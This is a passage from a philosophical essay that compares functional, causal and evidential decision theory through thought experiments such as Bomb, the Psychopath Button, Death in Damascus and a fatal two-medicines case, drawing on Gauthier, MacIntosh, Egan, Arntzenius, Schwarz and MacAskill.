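He presumably meant this limit to exclude suicidal plans, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose the emperor captures the same woman every year. Nine times he sees that she would stand still and lets her go, and the tenth time he misjudges her. Without her policy, she would very probably have died in the first year. Even if she dies now, she has gained about nine years of life and so has fared better than she would have without it. By Gauthier's test, she should stand still and let the bear kill her, although she could run and perhaps live for decades. The rule that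 an agent should act on a disposition that has benefited her gives the same verdict. That rule required the sleeper to drink poison after thirty good years, though the sleeper never planned anything, whereas this woman adopted her policy herself.

MacIntosh raises a further objection, which he calls the reversion problem, to both of Gauthier's theories. Both recommend that an agent acquire a disposition because other people will see it and respond. But once they have responded, she would gain by going back to ordinary maximising, so the reason she had for acquiring the disposition now seems to be a reason to drop it. He concludes that, when followed consistently, Gauthier's theories recommend the same acts as the orthodox theory they were meant to replace. Gauthier can reply that an agent who expected to revert could never have had the disposition. That explains why she doesn't revert, but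 it doesn't show that reverting would be wrong.

### Treating the predictor as a player

The July 2026 post that proposes a "pragmatic" FDT uses game theory to analyse these cases. It compares Bomb with an attack by a ransomware gang, which can encrypt a company's data and demand payment. If the company refuses, the gang has wasted its effort and attracted the police. The gang therefore tries to predict what each company would do, and attacks only those it expects to pay. A company that would refuse is rarely attacked, but it loses its data when the gang predicts wrongly. The post treats that loss as part of following a good policy, and says that games often involve accepting a loss in one branch to gain in the others.

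The comparison fits Blackmail and the bear, where the predictor has a motive for leaving some people alone, whereas in Bomb the author has to supply one. But game theory doesn't generally support refusing to pay. The usual method is to work backwards from the last move. After an attack, paying costs the company less than losing the data, so it pays, and the gang, foreseeing this, attacks. Another method is to look for strategies that neither side would want to change while the other's stayed the same, but this doesn't support refusing either. If the gang sometimes attacks by mistake, and the company takes the gang's behaviour as fixed, paying after an attack is still the better strategy.

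Refusing wins only if the company's policy counts as a first move to which the gang responds. This is a reasonable way to describe an accurate forecast, but FDT and its critics disagree about whether a company that has already been attacked should still see its policy this way. The author more or less accepts this, saying that critics judge the choice within the branch where the attack has happened, while defenders judge the whole policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle who is correct.

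The other half of the post describes a procedure that avoids the question of whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. The agent works out what CDT recommends and treats it as the default. She then looks for a correspondence between her own decision process and something else in the world, such as the predictor's model of her. The two need only match after their inputs and outputs have been relabelled, so MacAskill's calculator with the odd minus signs would count as a match for ours. She estimates how likely the correspondence is to be real and calculates what she would gain by relying on it. With the remaining probability, she assumes that the world does not respond to her policy. If no correspondence gives a better result than the default, she does what CDT recommends.

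This makes FDT easier to apply and more cautious. In the case of the blackmailer who errs once in ten million times, there may be some chance that he isn't predicting anybody and threatens everyone he can. Refusing then beats paying the $1 only if that chance is below about one in a million, so a pragmatic agent will nearly always pay. In the bear case, the agent should stand still if she thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that the emperor's decision depends on what she would do.

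But the procedure doesn't specify whether she should use the probability from before or after the cage opened, and the choice can reverse the answer. Suppose she began 90% confident that the emperor was reading her, and thought that otherwise he would release the bear on anyone. If she expects to stand still, the open cage is a surprise, and her confidence falls to about 8%, so she should run. If she expects to run, the open cage is what she would predict, and her confidence stays at about 90%, so she should stand still. An agent who updates this way can't settle on either answer. If she uses the earlier probability, she will stand still, but then the pragmatic version needs the same defence of the prior as the original.

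The author also says the agent should fall back on CDT when others try to use a correspondence to extort something from her. Taken literally, this means paying the blackmailer, because CDT recommends paying once the threat has been made.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz thinks that people can get most of the protection they need against blackmail without a new decision theory. Someone with a strong sense of pride may prefer being ruined along with the blackmailer to giving in. If she follows CDT, she will act on that preference and refuse to pay. A good predictor will foresee this and leave her alone, as he would an FDT agent.

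In his own example, pride protects her only if she minds giving in at least as much as losing $999,999. The prisoner needs less pride relative to what she stands to lose. If she values her life at $10 million, a 10% chance of escape is worth $1 million to her, so she will stand still if denying the emperor his entertainment is worth more than that. This isn't absurd, as people have died to avoid giving a tyrant satisfaction.

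A policy can also be fitted to the circumstances more closely than pride can. Suppose one blackmailer in a hundred threatens everyone, whatever he expects them to do. An FDT agent who knows this will pay the $1. The proud agent refuses, and every such blackmailer she meets ruins her. She may not regret it, but anyone who gave her this pride to protect her from ruin has made a mistake. They could try to give her just enough pride for the blackmailers she is likely to meet, but they would have to compare policies, as FDT does, to find the right amount.

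Concern for other people, which Schwarz recommended for the identical prisoners, makes nuclear deterrence harder. The more a leader cares about everybody, the less willing she will be to kill 100 million people after deterrence has failed. MacIntosh finds it strange that, on Gauthier's later theory, people can't deter massive harm because they are averse to it. To deter an attack by changing her preferences, the leader would have to start caring more about revenge than about innocent lives, which is the self-corruption Kavka described.

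MacIntosh thinks that if a rational agent can benefit only by intending to do something that would frustrate her present aims, she should first adopt aims that the action would serve. A person who wants to be trusted, for instance, should come to care more about keeping promises than about whatever she hoped to gain from them. She later keeps her word because she now values that most, so she isn't acting against her preferences. Many philosophers will call this bad faith, but MacIntosh argues that forbidding it leads to contradictions.

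This avoids Parfit's objection but has two drawbacks. The prisoner who has learned to value defiance above her life doesn't act irrationally when she stands still, but she dies for something she came to value only because valuing it would help her to live. The change also has to come before the emperor looks at her face. If the cage is already open and she still wants only to survive, learning to value defiance would do her no good.

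James objected that adjusting an agent's preferences in this way abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, leaving no standard for comparing decision theories. He likened thought experiments to software tests that take a strategy and return a score, and claimed that FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post. In the bear case, for example, which strategy does better depends on when the test begins. If it begins when the emperor looks at the prisoners' faces, 99 in 100 of those who would stand still survive, compared with about 11 in 100 of those who would run. If it begins when the cage opens, ten in 100 of those who run survive, and none of those who stand still do.

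## The Psychopath Button and Death in Damascus: how causal decision theory fares with fatal choices

A decision theory that gives some terrible verdicts may still be the best available if its rivals give worse ones. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill rejects this defense of FDT, calling its verdict in Bomb much more implausible than even the worst verdicts of CDT or EDT. He concludes that FDT looks unmotivated whether we judge theories by intuitions about cases or by which agents get more utility. But agents who follow CDT or EDT also die in some thought experiments, sometimes to save a dollar.

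### The Psychopath Button

Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005; published in a journal in 2007) gives the best-known case. Paul is deciding whether to press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Pressing the button can't make him a psychopath, because he either already is one or isn't.

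Let not pressing be worth 0 to him, pressing and surviving +10, and dying −100. He thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 95% chance if he presses. The value of pressing is then:

- Under CDT: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5
- Under EDT: 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5

So EDT recommends leaving the button alone, and CDT seems to recommend pressing it. Egan thinks pressing is irrational and says nearly everyone shares this intuition. He objects that CDT endorses doing what you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome. He had been a causal decision theorist himself and regretted having no other theory to offer.

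Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, replies that Egan's cases add nothing to the existing objections to CDT. If Newcomb's problem doesn't refute the theory, he argues, Egan's cases don't either. But someone who decides to take both of Newcomb's boxes can go on thinking that this is $1,000 better than taking one, whereas Paul's reason for pressing disappears as soon as he decides to press.

### Deliberating until the options balance

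If Paul decides to press, he should become 95% sure that he is a psychopath, and even CDT then values pressing at −94.5. If he decides not to press, he can be confident that he isn't one, and pressing looks attractive again. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) considers this a defect in standard CDT, because a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision.

Arntzenius starts from the fact that Paul's beliefs about himself depend on what he expects to do. If Paul is 5% confident that he is a psychopath, and nobody who leaves the button alone is one, he must expect to press with a probability of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. But CDT gives him a reason to press, which should raise that probability and, with it, his confidence that he is a psychopath. Arntzenius has him raise the probability of pressing a little and recalculate, until he has no reason to change it further.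 James Joyce made a similar proposal in 2012. As *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains it, each calculation gives the agent free evidence about what she will do, and she should take all of it into account before she acts.

Paul stops when pressing is worth the same as not pressing. If *q* is his credence that he is a psychopath, this happens when

10 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* = 0, so *q* = 10/110 = 1/11

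He then expects to press with a probability of about 9.6%. (Arntzenius, who uses the same utilities, prints 9/110 for *q*. This looks like a slip, since pressing would still be worth +1.)

It is less clear what Paul should do. Arntzenius tentatively holds that decision theory determines only what Paul should believe about his own act at the end of deliberation, and admits that this is odd. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, thinks Paul should end up undecided, and suggests that some process below conscious reasoning then selects the act. According to Schwarz, CDT never leads a rational agent to decide to press, because once she had decided to press, not pressing would look far better. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that Arntzenius's proposal miscalculates expected utility in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. *Causal Decision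 Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* maintains that CDT needs no modification.

Ahmed has tried to show that CDT is committed to pressing anyway. He compares Egan's button, A, with a button B that also kills all psychopaths and costs a small fee, but which ordinary people press too. If Paul could only press B or do nothing, he should press B, since he is probably not a psychopath. If he had to press one of the two buttons, CDT would recommend A, which saves him the fee whether or not he is a psychopath. Ahmed concludes that since A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing, A must be better than doing nothing.

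Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on what else Paul can do. If he must press one button and knows that he will press A, he should be confident that he is a psychopath and expect to die. If he can also do nothing, he should expect not to press A, and pressing it looks much less bad. This answers Ahmed's argument because its three comparisons rely on different beliefs about whether Paul is a psychopath.

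Reflection improves CDT's verdict but doesn't make it harmless. If 1,000 people like Paul end up undecided in this way and their credences are accurate, about 96 press and about 91 die. Their average result is about −9, while not pressing would have given them all 0. Levinstein and Soares make the same complaint about a similar case, in which a would-be assassin may have a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot and certain to miss.

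FDT doesn't clearly do better, because its recommendation depends on what makes someone a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares assume that psychopathy depends on what a person's decision procedure would return in various circumstances. An FDT agent then reasons that she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button, so she doesn't press it. But they also mention that psychopathy might bypass a person's reasoning and partly control her acts directly, which is how they treat the assassin's lesion. One person in five has the lesion, missing is worth −30 and hitting is worth +10, so whenever the assassin's reasoning controls her hand, FDT values shooting at 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = +2 and recommends it. If psychopathy worked like the lesion and 5% of people had it, FDT would value pressing at +4.5 and recommend that too.

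### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a case in 1978 in which the agent can't settle on either option. In the version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He is a perfect predictor, and he must go to the city where he predicted yesterday that she would be. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she will die if she and Death are in the same city. She values her life at $1,000.

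If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she should be 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But the more she leans towards fleeing, the more dangerous Aleppo looks. The two options are worth the same when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay. Joyce thinks she may then choose either. If agents like her flee as often as they expect to, nearly half of them pay $1 to flee, and all of them die.

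FDT recommends staying. Death's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, so he will meet her wherever she goes, and staying saves her the dollar it would cost to flee. EDT also recommends staying. A causal theorist can reply that she doesn't know where Death is, and that if he is in Damascus, fleeing would save her life. Levinstein and Soares think this reply offers little comfort, since she knows that she will die either way. Still, following CDT costs her only a dollar, and she will die before she can spend it.

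A variation by Ahmed is much worse for CDT. Travel is now free, but for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin and let it choose the city. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. She has an even chance of living if she buys it and will certainly die if she doesn't. FDT and EDT value buying the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and not buying it at $0. CDT also values buying it at $499, but whatever probabilities she assigns to where Death will be, CDT values going to at least one of the cities at $500 or more, so it recommends keeping the dollar. By this reasoning she shouldn't pay even a cent for the coin, however much she values her life.

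Levinstein and Soares doubt that even a committed causal theorist would turn the coin down, and accept that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it. So they add a third case, aimed at every standard version of CDT. The agent can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth $500 to her because she will talk to the gods, and surviving is worth −$1 because the climb is expensive. Wherever Death is, a CDT agent will think either city is better than climbing. If he is in the city she chooses, she gets $0, which is still better than the −$1 she would get by surviving on Olympus. If he is in the other city, she gets $1,000 instead of −$1, and if he is on Olympus, she gets $1,000 instead of $500. So she goes to one of the cities, where she dies and gets $0, while FDT and EDT agents climb Olympus, where they die and get $500.

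### Two medicines

EDT can be just as costly. Arntzenius imagines Mary, who bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, which the Yankees win 90% of the time. A winning bet on the Yankees pays $1 and a losing one costs $2, while a winning bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a losing one costs $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. EDT always tells her to bet on the Red Sox, because that bet pays more if she hears that she will win and costs less if she hears that she will lose. She loses an average of 70 cents a game, whereas always betting on the Yankees would have gained her an average of 70 cents.

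The same structure can be fatal. Suppose an agent has a deadly infection and has time to take only one of two drugs. One costs $2 and cures the common strain, which nine in ten patients have. The other costs $1 and cures only the rare strain. A perfect predictor tells her whether the drug she will take will work. If he says it will, she expects to live whichever drug she takes, and if he says it won't, she expects to die whichever she takes, so under EDT she takes the $1 drug in both cases. Nine in ten patients who follow EDT die, though only one in ten would have died if they had all taken the $2 drug.

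A patient who hears that her drug will fail, and knows that she will take the cheaper one, can work out that she has the common strain and that the more expensive drug would cure her. She still takes the cheaper one, because taking the other would be evidence that she has the rare strain. Her choice is uncomfortably similar to taking Left in Bomb.

### Probable deaths and certain ones

The obvious defence of MacAskill's claim is weak, because it can't matter very much that Paul will only probably die if he presses, whereas the agent in Bomb is certain to die if she takes Left. If one bomb in twenty failed to explode, taking Left would carry a 95% chance of death, the same as pressing the button does for Paul, and Guaranteed Payoffs would no longer apply. FDT would still recommend Left, and hardly anyone would find this much more sensible.

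In Death in Damascus, as in Bomb, the agent is sure how each act will end. She will die whether she stays or flees, and fleeing will also cost her a dollar. CDT permits her to flee, and this doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs because she is uncertain which city Death is in. But MacAskill's reason for the principle is that an agent who knows how each act will end can just compare the outcomes, and this seems to apply to her too. To defend fleeing, a causal theorist has to distinguish between what will happen if she flees and what fleeing would cause.

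A better defence of MacAskill's claim is that the danger in Bomb doesn't depend on what the agent is inclined to do. If she changes her mind and takes Right, she will still believe that Left would have killed her. But if Paul decides not to press the button, he will believe that pressing it would probably have been safe. So a causal reasoner who is about to press has a reason to stop, by her own standards, while an FDT agent can reflect indefinitely and still take Left.

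Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* illustrates the same contrast with two boxes that have identical contents. Each holds $100 if a predictor forecast that you would take the left box, and $10 if he forecast the right. An EDT agent would pay up to $90 extra for the left box, but a friend who could see inside both would think she was wasting her money. Gallow concludes that people who control only their beliefs about something, not the thing itself, should ask how their options would look to a better-informed onlooker.

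An onlooker who knows whether Paul is a psychopath will advise him to press the button only if he isn't one, and Paul doesn't know which advice he would get. In Bomb, everyone who can see the boxes will advise taking Right, and the agent can see them herself. If we judge choices by what an informed onlooker would advise, her mistake in taking Left is different in kind from Paul's. But one-boxers can't use this test against FDT, since everyone who could see into Newcomb's boxes would advise taking both. And an FDT agent will say that the onlooker, too, has wrongly stopped counting the worlds in which Left is empty.

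### Counting the deaths

MacAskill's other ground was utility. The result depends on whether one counts everybody who enters the situation or only those who see what the agent sees when she chooses:

| Verdict | Deaths among all who enter | Deaths among those in the agent's position |
|---|---|---|
| FDT: take Left in Bomb | 1 in a trillion trillion, against none | All, against none |
| CDT: remain undecided about the button | 1 in 11, against none | 1 in 11, against none |
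| CDT: refuse the random coin | All, against half | All, against half |
| EDT: take the cheaper drug | 9 in 10, against 1 in 10 | All or none, depending on what the predictor said |

FDT has the worst record if one starts counting after the agent has seen the bomb, but the best if one starts earlier. Refusing the coin looks bad either way. A CDT agent who refuses it can't attribute the deaths to an earlier moment, because she can still buy the coin when she chooses. She can say, however, that unlike the agent in Bomb, she doesn't know which of her options is safe.

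MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposed that decision theory should account for an agent's uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. He argued that this explains people's differing intuitions about the smoking case and the Psychopath Button, and that it favours the causal approach over the evidential one. One simple way to do this is to average the values that the theories assign, weighted by the agent's confidence in each. This assumes that the values are comparable between theories, which is disputable. If Paul divides his confidence between CDT and EDT, and takes CDT's value for pressing to be +4.5, he should press only if he is more than about 95.5% sure of CDT.

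The same method roughly measures how extreme the other verdicts are. If the agent in Bomb values her life at $10 million, she should take Left only if she is more than 99.999% sure that FDT is correct. If the agent in Damascus values her life at the same amount and the coin costs $100, she should refuse the coin only if she is more than 99.998% sure that CDT is correct.
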